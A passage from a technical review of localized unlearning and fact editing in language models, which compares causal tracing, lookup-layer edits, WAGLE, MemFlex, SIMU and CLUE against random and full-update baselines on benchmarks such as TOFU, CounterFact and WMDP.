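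Chen and colleagues got better results with a compromise, ranking neurons by their average importance across wordings minus a penalty for how much that importance varied. Erasing the top neurons scored 0.30 on other wordings and 0.88 on unrelated answers, and raised perplexity by only 9%. It is therefore better to use several wordings when locating a fact before unlearning, though a score of 0.30 still leaves most of the reworded questions unaffected.

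Rewording is a mild test, because the new question still asks for the same thing neutrally. Xie and colleagues deliberately tried to bring old answers back. They edited a model to name Donald Trump as president, then put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the original prompt, and the model answered Biden again. They call this superficial editing. When they opened the prompt with a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to that answer in 55% of cases after a ROME edit, and in 73% after an edit by AlphaEdit, a newer method. They built the test set from cases that had already shown the problem, so these percentages don't measure how often edits fail in general.

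They traced the reversals to a few attention heads in later layers. Switching these heads off after a ROME edit lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new one's from 16% to 21%. They found similar heads in unlearned versions of LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct. Removing the 10% of directions in the heads' output that contributed most to the supposedly forgotten answer cut its probability from 54% to 29%.

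Xie and colleagues interpret this as old knowledge surviving in the later attention layers. But all three kinds of opening in their editing tests mention the old answer, so the heads may simply copy "Biden" from the prompt. A test that hinted at the old answer without naming it would help to separate copying from recall. In either case, an edit that works on ordinary questions can fail because of components that nobody edited.

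### Why an important component can be a poor place to edit

Deleting a component that is important to a fact may not remove the fact. For example, suppose the model answers "Seattle" whenever the evidence for it in the stream exceeds 2, and two MLP layers each add 3. Causal tracing would find both layers important, because restoring either one brings the answer back. But deleting either one leaves 3, so the model still answers "Seattle". Switching off one component at a time would lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that neither layer matters. Chang and colleagues saw signs of this in real models. Zero-Out, which measures each neuron's effect directly, was not the best method for choosing groups of neurons to remove.

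They also found that memorised text is spread over many layers. In GPT2-XL, they switched off about 300 neurons, either spread across the layers or all in one layer. Spreading them out erased the target text much more effectively than using any single layer except layer 1. Switching off neurons in layer 1 erased the target but also badly damaged the other memorised texts, probably because the lowest layers do basic processing that all text needs.

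A component can also be important because it carries a fact that another part of the model stores. Disabling the attention head that copies "Seattle" from the subject to the end of the prompt may stop the model from answering this question, but the city is still in the residual stream at "Needle", where another head could pick it up when the question is worded differently. Brief retraining might only need to repair the connection. Disabling the head may also make the model worse at recalling where other landmarks are, if the same head copies their locations.

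Even a correct map of where a model keeps a fact may become outdated during unlearning, because unlearning changes the model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that a forward-looking method of choosing what to edit did better, and gave more stable results, than methods that rely on a fixed map (static localisation).

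## Does editing the layers that look up a fact remove it more thoroughly?

Causal tracing ranks the parts of a model by how much each one affects the answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that this ranking picks out the wrong stage of recall. They divide recall into fact lookup, in early and middle MLP layers, and attribute extraction, in later attention heads and MLPs. The extraction components act directly on the output and serve many facts, so methods that measure effects on the output tend to select them. Guo and colleagues use the term "output tracing" for these methods, which include causal tracing and its faster approximation, attribution patching.

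An edit to the extraction stage might stop the model from completing "Jae Crowder plays the sport of" with "basketball" but leave the sport in the residual stream, where a multiple-choice question or brief retraining could still recover it. An edit to the lookup layers should keep the sport out of the stream.

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing doesn't predict which layer is best to edit. Guo and colleagues agree, and in their own tests, edits guided by output tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. But they think the problem is output tracing rather than localisation in general, and that finding the lookup layers does give useful guidance.

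The first preprint appeared in October 2024, and a considerably expanded version followed by December. The 2025 conference version has the same abstract as both preprints, including the claim that edits to the lookup layers resist relearning. But the evidence for that claim changed a good deal between the two preprints.

### Two ways to find the lookup layers

The easier case is the Sports Facts dataset, which comes from Nanda and colleagues' 2023 study of how a small model, Pythia-2.8B, recalls facts. It pairs each of 1,567 athletes with football, baseball or basketball. Because there are only three possible answers, Guo and colleagues could train a linear probe on each layer to predict an athlete's sport. The probes' accuracy rose sharply across layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B (28 layers in total) and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Llama-3-8B (32 layers). Guo and colleagues therefore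 treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup mechanism.

The probes show where the sport becomes readable, but the attention layers in the same blocks could have helped put it there. Guo and colleagues found attention heads after layer 2 that affected it. They left those heads out of the editable set because the heads might serve other functions, and because earlier studies had attributed the main role to MLPs.

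Probes of this kind wouldn't work on CounterFact, because its answers don't fall into a few classes. Guo and colleagues instead used path patching twice, on the facts whose correct answer the model gave more than 50% probability. They first corrupted the direct path from each attention head or MLP to the output, and measured how much this changed the gap between the raw scores of a correct and an incorrect answer. They treated the components with a large direct effect as the extraction mechanism. Next, they corrupted only the paths from each MLP to that mechanism, and treated the MLPs that changed the gap by more than 0.02 as the lookup layers. For Gemma-2-9B, their first preprint lists layers 3–5, 7–10 and 14–17, eleven MLPs in all.

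The second pass still measures an effect on the output, but counts only the part that travels through the extraction components. In practice, the two kinds of method can select some of the same parameters. For an edit to 16 CounterFact facts, causal tracing selected components that contained 36% of the lookup parameters and 30% of the parameters in extraction MLPs. Attribution patching fits the theory better, with 9% of the lookup parameters and 60% of those in extraction MLPs. Causal tracing can also point to different layers depending on the token examined. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) traced two recent Llama models and found that the effects of MLPs at the subject's last token peaked in the early layers, while effects at the prompt's last token peaked in the middle layers.

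### The edits and their controls

Most of the experiments replace facts with false ones. In one task, 16 or 64 athletes each get one of the two wrong sports. In another, every athlete in a chosen sport becomes a golfer. The CounterFact tasks give 16 or 64 facts a false answer, either all at once or, in a separate test with 64 facts, in four batches of 16. Guo and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

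where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}}$ is the prediction loss on the new answers, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss on other facts from the same dataset, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the loss on the Pile, a large collection of general text.

The lookup, output-tracing and random editable sets all have the same number of parameters. One random set draws on all components and another only on MLPs. Two larger sets, all the MLPs and the whole model, test whether restricting the edit helps at all. These comparisons include both baselines needed to support a claim about localisation, but they don't control for depth. The sports lookup layers are all early in the model, whereas random MLPs can come from anywhere in it. If lookup edits work better, it could be because early layers are good places to edit, regardless of what they store. Editing a neighbouring block of early layers would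 have been a better control.

The tuning was also uneven. In the revised preprint, Guo and colleagues tried six learning rates for the lookup set, the causal-tracing set and the global update, and kept the rate for each that did best on ordinary prompts and general text. The best rate depended strongly on the location, and for 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B it was ten times higher for the lookup layers than for the whole model. But the random components used the settings tuned for causal tracing, and the random MLPs used those tuned for lookup. This may have put the random controls at a disadvantage, although every editable set did about equally well on ordinary prompts.

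### Asking the question in another format

That near-tie on ordinary prompts is consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME edits worked at almost every layer they tried. The differences appeared when Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions and put a few correctly answered examples in the prompt. After edits to individual athletes, models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more often than models edited elsewhere, by an average of more than 40 percentage points across the three models and both sizes of forget set.

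When the task was to change a whole sport to golf, editing most locations worked about equally well, with lookup edits slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. Changing individual athletes' sports may need a different kind of edit. A late component can turn every "basketball" into "golf" without any information about the athlete. But if Jae Crowder becomes a baseball player and another basketball player becomes a footballer, the edit has to depend on the athlete, and the model retrieves what it knows about each athlete in the early layers. If this explanation is right, lookup edits should help most with scattered individual facts. Removing everything a model knows about a dangerous subject may be closer to the whole-sport task, where lookup edits had little advantage.

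On CounterFact, lookup edits again did best on multiple-choice questions and caused slightly less damage to neighbouring facts. They also did best on paraphrases, except when the edits came in batches, where editing random components did better. Guo and colleagues suggest that splitting a large forget set into batches makes the edits more robust, but the batched runs trained for 100 steps instead of 50, which could account for the small improvement.

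The first preprint gives exact figures for 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-2-9B. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%, the model still chose the original answer 29.5% of the time after lookup edits, 39.0% after edits to all the MLPs, 41.1% after a global update and 48.1% after causal-tracing edits. With only 16 facts, the gap between lookup edits and all-MLP edits is about one and a half questions.

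### Removing a fact without replacing it

One task asks the model to forget without teaching it a new answer. Guo and colleagues trained it to stop naming basketball as the sport of basketball players. With $p$ for the probability of the correct sport, the forget loss is $-\log(1-p)$. Its gradient fades as $p$ approaches zero, as NPO's does, so it avoids the runaway updates of gradient ascent. The first preprint reports these results for Gemma-7B, and the revised one repeats them:

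| Editable set | Basketball, ordinary prompt | Other athletes | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

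The attribution patching row supports the theory well. The model never named basketball after the ordinary prompt, but picked it 76.7% of the time from a list of four sports. The random control can't be used to judge robustness. That model still named basketball 95.2% of the time on the ordinary prompt, so there was little forgetting for a new question format to reverse.

Guo and colleagues count the lowest multiple-choice score as the best, and the lookup edit scores lowest, at 11.0%. But someone who knew nothing about these athletes would pick basketball about a quarter of the time, so a score well below that suggests that the model learned to avoid the answer. If the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never known the fact, the all-MLP and global updates come closer, at 27.9% and 19.6%.

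The lookup edit also has the highest MMLU score, 1.8 points above the global update. Some of that gap may come from the learning rate, because Guo and colleagues used the same one for every set of editable parameters in the first preprint. When they later tuned a global update of the same model to edit facts about 64 athletes, the best rate was one fifth as high.

### Teaching half of the facts back

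For the relearning test in the revised preprint, Guo and colleagues split the edited athletes in half, retrained the model on the true sports of one half, and tested it on the other. The retraining data doesn't include the second half, so correct answers about those athletes suggest that the old knowledge survived. They trained for 20 steps with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's frozen weights.

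Models edited with causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten answers, while those with edited lookup layers recovered only about 20%. Guessing among three sports would get about a third right, so the 20% is little evidence that the knowledge survived, though the models may just have kept giving the false sports they had learned.

The other baselines make this result much less impressive. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues describe random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model as "competitive" with the lookup layers on the same test. Causal tracing was a bad guide to where to edit, but if a random set of the same size resists relearning about as well, this evidence gives little reason to search for lookup layers.

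The results on the other tasks don't show which edits remove facts more thoroughly. Every model edited to forget a whole sport recovered completely, but Guo and colleagues consider that test invalid because a model that relearns the sport of half the basketball players can reasonably generalise to the rest. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, regardless of which parameters were edited.

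The same objection applies to a result in Guo and colleagues' first preprint. They made Gemma-7B forget basketball, then retrained it on two players, Boris Diaw and Jae Crowder. Accuracy on the other players returned within a few steps for every set of editable parameters except the lookup layers. They presented this as evidence of robustness, but the revised preprint omits the result.

### What remains inside the edited model

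Guo and colleagues also trained probes to identify the sports of unedited athletes, then applied them to the edited athletes. After output-tracing edits, probes in the early layers still detected the original sport, with accuracy peaking at almost 100%. After lookup edits, the probes detected the original sport less often than after any other edit, and they detected the new sport in earlier layers and more consistently.

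Much of this follows from the position of the edits. If an edit changes only layers 15 and above, layers 0 to 14 compute the same thing as before, so a probe there must still find the original sport. This confirms that a late edit leaves the old answer available inside the model, but an early edit may not destroy it either. The old association may survive in a form that the probe can't detect, or one layer may still add the old sport while another cancels it. Lookup edits also had no clear advantage in Gemma-2-9B, where editing random MLPs, editing all MLPs and the global update gave competitive probe results.

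Another attack used soft prompts, which are artificial input vectors tuned to draw out an answer. Guo and colleagues tuned them on half of the forget set and tested them on the other half. The soft prompts mostly failed, regardless of where the model had been edited. But for individual athletes in Gemma-2-9B, they recovered more than 60% of the original answers after output-tracing edits, compared with less than 40% after lookup, all-MLP and global edits.

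Guo and colleagues found better support for the two-stage account when they set individual weights to zero instead of retraining them. They trained a mask to choose which weights to zero within each editable set. With output tracing, zeroing far fewer weights stopped the model from naming basketball on the ordinary prompt, but the model could still answer multiple-choice questions. Only the masks in the lookup layers also worked on multiple-choice questions. Guo et al.'s earlier workshop paper, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (2024), likewise found that automated locating methods needed smaller edits but gave much less robust unlearning. We would expect this if the model uses a different small set of components to extract the fact for each kind of question.

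Guo and colleagues also counted how many weights the masks zeroed in each mechanism, to show that editing the other locations changes extraction. This evidence is weaker because the difference can be small. When each mask zeroed about 6 million weights for a CounterFact edit, the causal-tracing mask zeroed 0.15% of the weights in extraction MLPs and 0.13% of those in lookup MLPs. The labels "extraction" and "lookup" also come from path patching. *LACUNA* (2026) points out more generally that checking one locating method against another measures only whether they agree, since neither gives the true location.

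### From athletes to whole subjects

Guo and colleagues identified the lookup layers by hand, for facts with a named subject and a short answer. Knowledge of how to engineer a virus has no single subject token to examine and no short list of answers for a probe to predict. Their method would need substitutes for both to work on a benchmark like WMDP.

Replacing an answer is also an imperfect test of removal. In the conference's summary of *Mechanistic Unlearning*, the goal is to "fully remove knowledge from the weights", but a model can learn a false answer without losing the true one. ROME also edits an MLP, often an early one, and Xie and colleagues found that text about the old answer could bring it back after a ROME edit. Other early edits may have the same weakness, although ROME changes one matrix in one layer while Guo and colleagues retrain several whole MLPs.

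No direct replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest extension is *TULIP* (2026), which moves from single facts to whole fields of knowledge. It chooses layers separately for each input and distinguishes the layers that form an answer from those that read it out. On WMDP with Zephyr-7B, it reports the lowest accuracy of the compared methods on both biosecurity and cybersecurity, with MMLU accuracy largely preserved. Changing the readout layers appeared to harm general usefulness. But the competing methods use different losses as well as different layers, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of location. Low scores on new questions also don't prove that the knowledge is gone, since RMU achieved low scores too and Li and colleagues then reversed some of its effect by fine-tuning.

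RMU usually edits layers 5 to 7, which Li and colleagues chose by trial and error and which are close to the sports lookup layers. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, and steered those features at six depths in a 26-layer Gemma model. Steering at layer 3 reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions the most, and the effect shrank in deeper layers. However, a change at layer 3 affects every later layer, so the larger drop does not necessarily mean that the knowledge is stored there.

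Other work favours later layers. In *ZeroUnlearn*, editing the early layers that causal tracing had highlighted significantly harmed the Llama models' general capabilities, so the method targeted the middle layers instead. Dosajh and Sanghi preferred late layers because they resisted attacks that test whether a text was in the training data. These studies use different edits and measure different things, so they don't refute Guo and colleagues, but they are evidence against a general rule of editing early layers.

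Which matrix an edit changes may matter as well as which layer. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports that the best targets are the first matrix of each MLP and, in models that have one, the gating matrix, which also controls how strongly neurons fire. Changing the second matrix, which holds the value vectors, harmed general performance a lot and produced little unlearning. The proposed explanation is that only the first and gating matrices can switch a neuron off. Once a neuron is off, the training signal no longer reaches the weights on either side of it, so retraining can't easily bring it back. This could happen in any layer, which might help explain why edits to random MLPs resisted relearning about as well as edits to the lookup layers.

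There is more agreement that the last layers are a poor choice. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports weak unlearning from edits to the last two layers, even though the gradients there are large. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) compares editing the last layer with editing random weights on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, using gradient difference for both. Editing the last layer left cybersecurity accuracy unchanged at 45% and MMLU unchanged at 58.5%, so it may barely have changed the model. Editing random weights cut cybersecurity accuracy to 26.1%, close to guessing, and lowered MMLU by only 0.8 points.

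## Do weights chosen by gradients or circuits beat random choice and full updates?

Guo and colleagues found their lookup layers by hand, and someone would have to repeat that work for each new kind of fact. Using gradients takes less work. One backward pass over the forget set estimates how changing each weight would affect the forget loss, and a second pass does the same for the retain set. Weights that strongly affect the forget loss but have little effect on the retain loss seem like good ones to edit. Several methods score weights this way, and the papers introducing them all report better results than with a global update, but most include no comparison with randomly chosen weights.

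### WAGLE: a score for every weight

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, start from a thought experiment. Scale one weight slightly, let the model readjust until it minimises the retain loss again, and see how much the forget loss has changed. Nobody could run this for billions of weights, so they approximate it. They assume that the forget loss changes linearly for small adjustments, and that the retain loss curves equally in every direction, by an amount $\gamma$. For a weight $\theta_i$, with $g_i^f$ and $g_i^r$ for the gradients of the forget and retain losses, the score is then proportional to

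$$S_i = \theta_i\, g_i^f - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_i^r\, g_i^f.$$

The first term estimates how sensitive the forget loss is to shrinking the weight. The second corrects for the readjustment that protects the retain set. WAGLE ranks the weights by the absolute value of $S_i$ and freezes the lowest-ranked ones. On Llama2-7B-chat, scoring took about 4 minutes and unlearning about 30.

The score may not find weights that matter only for the forget set. For TOFU and WMDP, Jia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to one millionth, which multiplies the second term by a million, so that term probably dominates for most weights. The ranking uses the score's absolute value, so it would then favour weights with large gradients on both losses, whether those gradients have the same sign or opposite signs.

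WAGLE also edits most of the model's weights. Jia and colleagues tuned the share for each task, and the best share was typically between 80% and 95%, so in practice the method chooses which 5% to 20% to leave unchanged.

Their TOFU experiment trains the model to forget 10% of the invented authors and includes both a global update and a random control. The refusal training in the table below teaches the model to answer questions about the forgotten authors with phrases such as "I don't know". The forgetting score averages four measures. The retention score averages six, which cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts.

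| Loss | Weights edited | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | All | 0.516 | 0.812 |
| Gradient difference | Random | 0.495 | 0.809 |
| Gradient difference | WAGLE | 0.535 | 0.813 |
| NPO | All | 0.958 | 0.562 |
| NPO | Random | 0.955 | 0.423 |
| NPO | WAGLE | 0.960 | 0.619 |
| Refusal training | All | 0.723 | 0.889 |
| Refusal training | Random | 0.719 | 0.877 |
| Refusal training | WAGLE | 0.742 | 0.894 |

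WAGLE scores best with every loss, but most of its leads over the global update are 0.02 or less, and the main results are averages reported without a measure of spread. Updating randomly chosen weights did slightly worse than the global update on both scores with every loss, and much worse on retention with NPO. On this evidence, updating only some of the weights helps only if they are well chosen.

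The gains on WMDP are much larger. After a global update with gradient difference, Zephyr-7B answered 33.9% of the biosecurity questions and 34.8% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, and its MMLU accuracy was 44.6%. With WAGLE, the two hazardous scores were lower, at 32.2% and 30.4%, and MMLU was 55.3%. With NPO, WAGLE raised MMLU from 37.5% to 50.3%, again with slightly more forgetting. An improvement of 11 to 13 points from freezing at most a fifth or so of the weights is impressive. But the WMDP comparison doesn't include a random choice of weights, so it can't show whether WAGLE's particular choice mattered.

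Even so, RMU did better than WAGLE with gradient difference on the same model, on both sets of hazardous questions and on MMLU. Because the losses differ, this comparison doesn't show which weights are better to edit, but it suggests that choosing weights carefully made up for only part of the weakness of the older losses.

### MemFlex: modules where the gradients diverge

In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied cases where the forget and retain sets concern the same subject. A model might need to forget an author's home address but keep her genre and awards, or stop writing sequels to a novel but still be able to review it. They built a benchmark from 60 invented authors and 30 real books, and found that existing methods tended to erase both kinds of knowledge.

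Their selector, MemFlex, scores whole modules. It replaces the correct answer to a forget question with a random one, computes the gradient, and averages the result over five random answers. It repeats this for the retain set. Writing $G_f$ and $G_r$ for a module's two average gradients, MemFlex edits the module only if

$$\cos(G_f, G_r) < \mu \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert G_f\rVert > \sigma.$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, so the first condition is meant to exclude modules where forgetting would disturb the retained knowledge. The second excludes modules that hardly affect the forget set. Tian and colleagues set $\mu$ between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the model and topic. This threshold is lenient, because two gradients need to be only 16 to 23 degrees apart to pass.

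MemFlex was tested on chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B that had first been fine-tuned on the benchmark with LoRA. The modules it selects are parts of these LoRA adapters, so even the full update in this test changes only the adapters, not all of the model's weights. The closest comparison is with gradient ascent on the forget set plus ordinary training on the retain set. The figures are the percentage of forget questions that the model no longer answered correctly and the percentage of retain questions that it still answered correctly.

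| Model and topic | Forgotten, full update | Forgotten, MemFlex | Retained, full update | Retained, MemFlex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, privacy | 90.4 | 83.0 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
| Llama-2, copyright | 99.9 | 100.0 | 63.6 | 80.2 |
| Qwen-1.5, privacy | 95.8 | 89.4 | 57.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-1.5, copyright | 99.9 | 99.3 | 55.6 | 80.3 |

On copyright, MemFlex scored 17 to 25 points higher on retention with about equal forgetting. On privacy, its retention was also higher but it produced less forgetting, so some of its advantage may just reflect a gentler edit.

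The learning rates are a bigger problem. MemFlex used 0.0003, six times the 0.00005 used for every baseline. A fair comparison would have tuned the rate for the full update too. Tian and colleagues also ran no random control and didn't report what share of the weights MemFlex changed, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference came from which modules were chosen, how many were chosen, or the higher learning rate.

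SIMU (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025), a later method, makes a finer selection. It scores individual MLP neurons with a version of integrated gradients, then edits the top neurons and the attention layers with an optimiser that allows for the curvature of the loss. On TOFU, its threshold selected 722 of 131,072 MLP neurons in Llama2-7B but 29,554 of 32,768 in the smaller OLMo-1B, so it produced a sparse edit in only one of the two models. In Llama2-7B, exact answers on the retain set rose from 72.3% with the full update to 78.0% with SIMU, but exact answers on the forget set also rose, from 10.3% to 20.0%. The combined score was 0.796 for both. Leaving out neurons that also mattered to the retain set, which is roughly what MemFlex aims to do with modules, worked slightly worse than including them.

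### CLUE: turning circuits into a logic puzzle

A gradient gives each weight a separate score, which does not account for how the parts of a model work together. *CLUE*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one that tested reworded questions), uses circuits instead. A circuit is a small part of the model's network of components and connections that still reproduces its behaviour on a given task. CLUE finds one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set.

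CLUE then works out whether each component needs all of its inputs (an AND gate) or only one (an OR gate). Corrupting one input breaks an AND gate but restoring one doesn't repair it, whereas an OR gate survives the corruption of one input and recovers when one is restored. CLUE therefore runs both interventions and compares the connections they identify. This addresses a weakness of causal tracing, which can't distinguish a component the model needs from one it has a backup for.

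Next, CLUE writes the two circuits as logical formulas, $\Phi_f$ and $\Phi_r$, in which each neuron has the value 1 if the edit should preserve it and 0 if the edit should change it. (The "neurons" are the nodes of the circuit, which the formal definition describes as larger components such as MLPs and parts of attention heads.) A standard solver looks for values that satisfy

$$\Phi = \Phi_f \wedge \Phi_r \wedge \neg\,\text{output}_f \wedge \text{output}_r,$$

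which means that the forget circuit must fail and the retain circuit must still work.

For example, suppose the forget circuit works if either neuron A or neuron B works, while the retain circuit needs both B and C. Breaking the forget circuit requires changing A and B, but preserving the retain circuit requires keeping B and C. So A is a forget neuron, C is a retain neuron, and B is a conflict neuron. CLUE trains the forget neurons for one pass over the data with the forget loss alone, then the conflict neurons for five passes with both losses, and freezes everything else.

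Conflict neurons far outnumbered forget neurons. When the forget set was WMDP's cybersecurity material and the retain set was SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews, 3.7% of neurons were forget neurons and 44.2% were conflict neurons. Much of each circuit probably handles language in general, since a model seems unlikely to use nearly half of its neurons for something specific to both hacking and film reviews.

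Chen and colleagues claim that methods based on localisation preserve far more than global updates do. Here are their results on WMDP's biosecurity questions with Zephyr-7B, using refusal training as the forget loss and Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, as the retain set:

| Method | Weights changed | Biosecurity accuracy | Winogrande | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 64.5% | 72.9% | 62.4% |
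| Global update | 100% | 39.5% | 42.1% | 38.5% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 40.1% | 88.5% | 48.0% |
| CLUE | 56% | 38.3% | 99.5% | 49.9% |

The Winogrande column mostly measures what the models learned during unlearning. CLUE's model answered 99.5% of these questions correctly, far more than the original model did, so it must have improved at the retain task. The last column is a better test of preservation, and it shows that every method did serious damage. In the cybersecurity runs with the same retain set, MMLU accuracy was 28.5% after the global update, 33.4% with WAGLE and 41.0% with CLUE. Li and colleagues measured 58.1% for the unedited model. CLUE scored highest of the three methods, but all three results are poor compared with RMU's.

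The baselines may have been poorly tuned. Chen and colleagues describe a grid search over learning rates but give a single value, 0.00001, for every task, and they fixed the weight on the retain loss at 1 for every method. Guo and colleagues had found that the best learning rate for a global update could be a tenth of the best rate for their lookup layers. If that holds here, a shared rate would make the global update look destructive because its steps were too large.

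The forget loss in CLUE's comparison is also questionable. Jia and colleagues avoided refusal training on WMDP because its forget set is plain text instead of questions, and forcing refusals on plain text made the model forget unrelated things. The choice of loss could explain why WAGLE did so much worse in CLUE's comparison than in its own. Another baseline, MEMIT, changed about 74% of the weights in the biosecurity runs, although the published method rewrites facts by editing only a few MLP layers.

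CLUE's ablation is more informative, because it holds the loss and the schedule constant. For cybersecurity with SST-2 as the retain set, Chen and colleagues let the second stage edit every weight instead of only those of the conflict neurons. Forgetting hardly changed, but accuracy on SST-2 fell by 26.4 points and the average on other tests by 5.3. Restricting the second stage therefore helped at that learning rate. CLUE did not test a random mask of the same size, so the ablation does not show whether it mattered that the edited weights belonged to conflict neurons.

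The results offer some evidence that preserving general ability depends on more than how many weights a method changes. WAGLE kept more general ability than the MEMIT baseline, even though it changed 90% of the weights and MEMIT changed 74%. This is only a hint, because the baselines were adapted from methods with quite different purposes.

### Random selections in a fairer test

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) re-tested, under the same conditions, WAGLE, MemFlex and a simpler method they call Activations. Activations ranks value vectors by the size of their contribution. Chang and colleagues had already found that this score was poor at locating planted sentences.

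They mainly criticized earlier comparisons for measuring each method at a single point, so two methods that stopped at different points could seem to differ when they offered the same trade-off. This could have affected WAGLE's results with NPO, where all three runs had forgetting scores above 0.95, close to the maximum. At that level, further training can keep damaging the model without visibly increasing forgetting, so the random run may have retained less because it had gone further.

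Lee and colleagues therefore compare whole curves. They first unlearn until the model has forgotten nearly everything. Then they blend its weights $\theta$ with the original weights $\theta_o$,

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta,$$

and raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives a series of models that have forgotten more and more. These blends may differ from the models that one would get by stopping the training early, but the procedure is the same for every selector.

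They measure how much each blended model knows by its extraction strength. If $y$ is an answer with $|y|$ tokens, and the model needs the first $k$ of them before it can complete the rest exactly,

$$ES = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}.$$

A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the rest has an extraction strength of 0.75. Forgetting is one minus the average extraction strength on the forget set, and retention is the average on the retain set. Plotting retention against forgetting gives the extraction strength curve, and the area under it is called the AUES. A larger area means the model retains more for a given amount of forgetting.

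The second measure, MU95, is the forget quality of the blend whose overall utility on TOFU has fallen to 95% of the original. Forget quality comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's truth ratios differ from those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors. The values are negative because they are logarithms of a probability. Zero would mean the test found no difference, so higher is better.

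Lee and colleagues ranked the value vectors with each method, then applied NPO to the top 10% of vectors to make the model forget 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU. They compared the results with those from three random selections of the same size.

| Selection | AUES, Llama 3.1 8B | MU95, Llama 3.1 8B | AUES, OLMo 2 7B | MU95, OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 ± 0.005 | −14.87 ± 0.33 | 0.582 ± 0.001 | −14.13 ± 0.22 |
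| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selections did best on both measures in both models, though some of the gaps are small. WAGLE's AUES on Llama is within the random selections' margin of variation, and Activations comes close to random on OLMo's MU95. But if these scores identified the right vectors to edit, they should have clearly beaten random selection.

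None of the selections, including the random ones, came near the goal. Before unlearning, MU95's forget quality was −20.37 for Llama and −21.10 for OLMo. Even the best results correspond to a probability of less than one in a million that the unlearned model's answers come from the same distribution as those of a model that never knew the authors. All the methods compared forget rather little before utility starts to fall.

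The learning rates may explain why the selectors lost. Lee and colleagues adjusted the rate until each run forgot nearly everything, and in their settings WAGLE and Activations needed only a sixth of the rate used for random vectors. The selectors seem to find vectors that strongly influence the forget set, but those vectors apparently also strongly influence the retain set, so a small step in them harms performance on the retain set at least as much as a large step elsewhere.

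Random vectors may also have benefited from being spread across the model. A ranking can concentrate its choices in a few layers, and Chang and colleagues usually got poor results when they switched off neurons concentrated in this way. Randomly choosing the same number of vectors in each layer as WAGLE did would test this explanation.

### Were WAGLE and MemFlex tested as designed?

WAGLE scores single weights and MemFlex scores LoRA modules, but Lee and colleagues made both score value vectors so that every method would edit the same kind of unit. They acknowledge that this may not reflect the original designs, and it changes WAGLE quite a lot. The original ranks single weights by the absolute size of their scores, whereas Lee and colleagues gave each value vector the average score of its weights, which lets positive and negative scores cancel. They also edited 10% of the vectors, far below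 the 80% to 95% of weights that Jia and colleagues found to work best.

Further tests of WAGLE used Llama 3.1 8B. The last test follows the original procedure and edits the 80% of individual weights with the highest scores.

| Test | AUES, random | AUES, WAGLE | MU95, random | MU95, WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of value vectors, NPO | 0.521 ± 0.004 | 0.526 | −14.34 ± 0.48 | −16.82 |
| 10% of value vectors, RMU | 0.493 ± 0.003 | 0.498 | −18.95 ± 0.28 | −19.15 |
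| 80% of single weights, NPO | 0.536 ± 0.001 | 0.532 | −11.40 ± 0.02 | −13.54 |

WAGLE's AUES is only 0.005 higher in the first two tests. Its MU95 is clearly worse in both NPO tests and about equal when the loss is RMU, which produced hardly any forgetting on this measure. In the test of the original procedure, random weights did better on both measures. The choice of unit therefore doesn't explain WAGLE's failure on TOFU.

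The defence still applies to MemFlex, because Lee and colleagues did not repeat this check with its LoRA modules. MemFlex was also designed for forget and retain sets that describe the same people or books, whereas TOFU splits its data by author. Lee and colleagues did not test CLUE or SIMU either. A better locator might not have helped, since they found no clear benefit even from editing the value vectors where they had planted the facts themselves.

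### Fewer weights, or the right ones?

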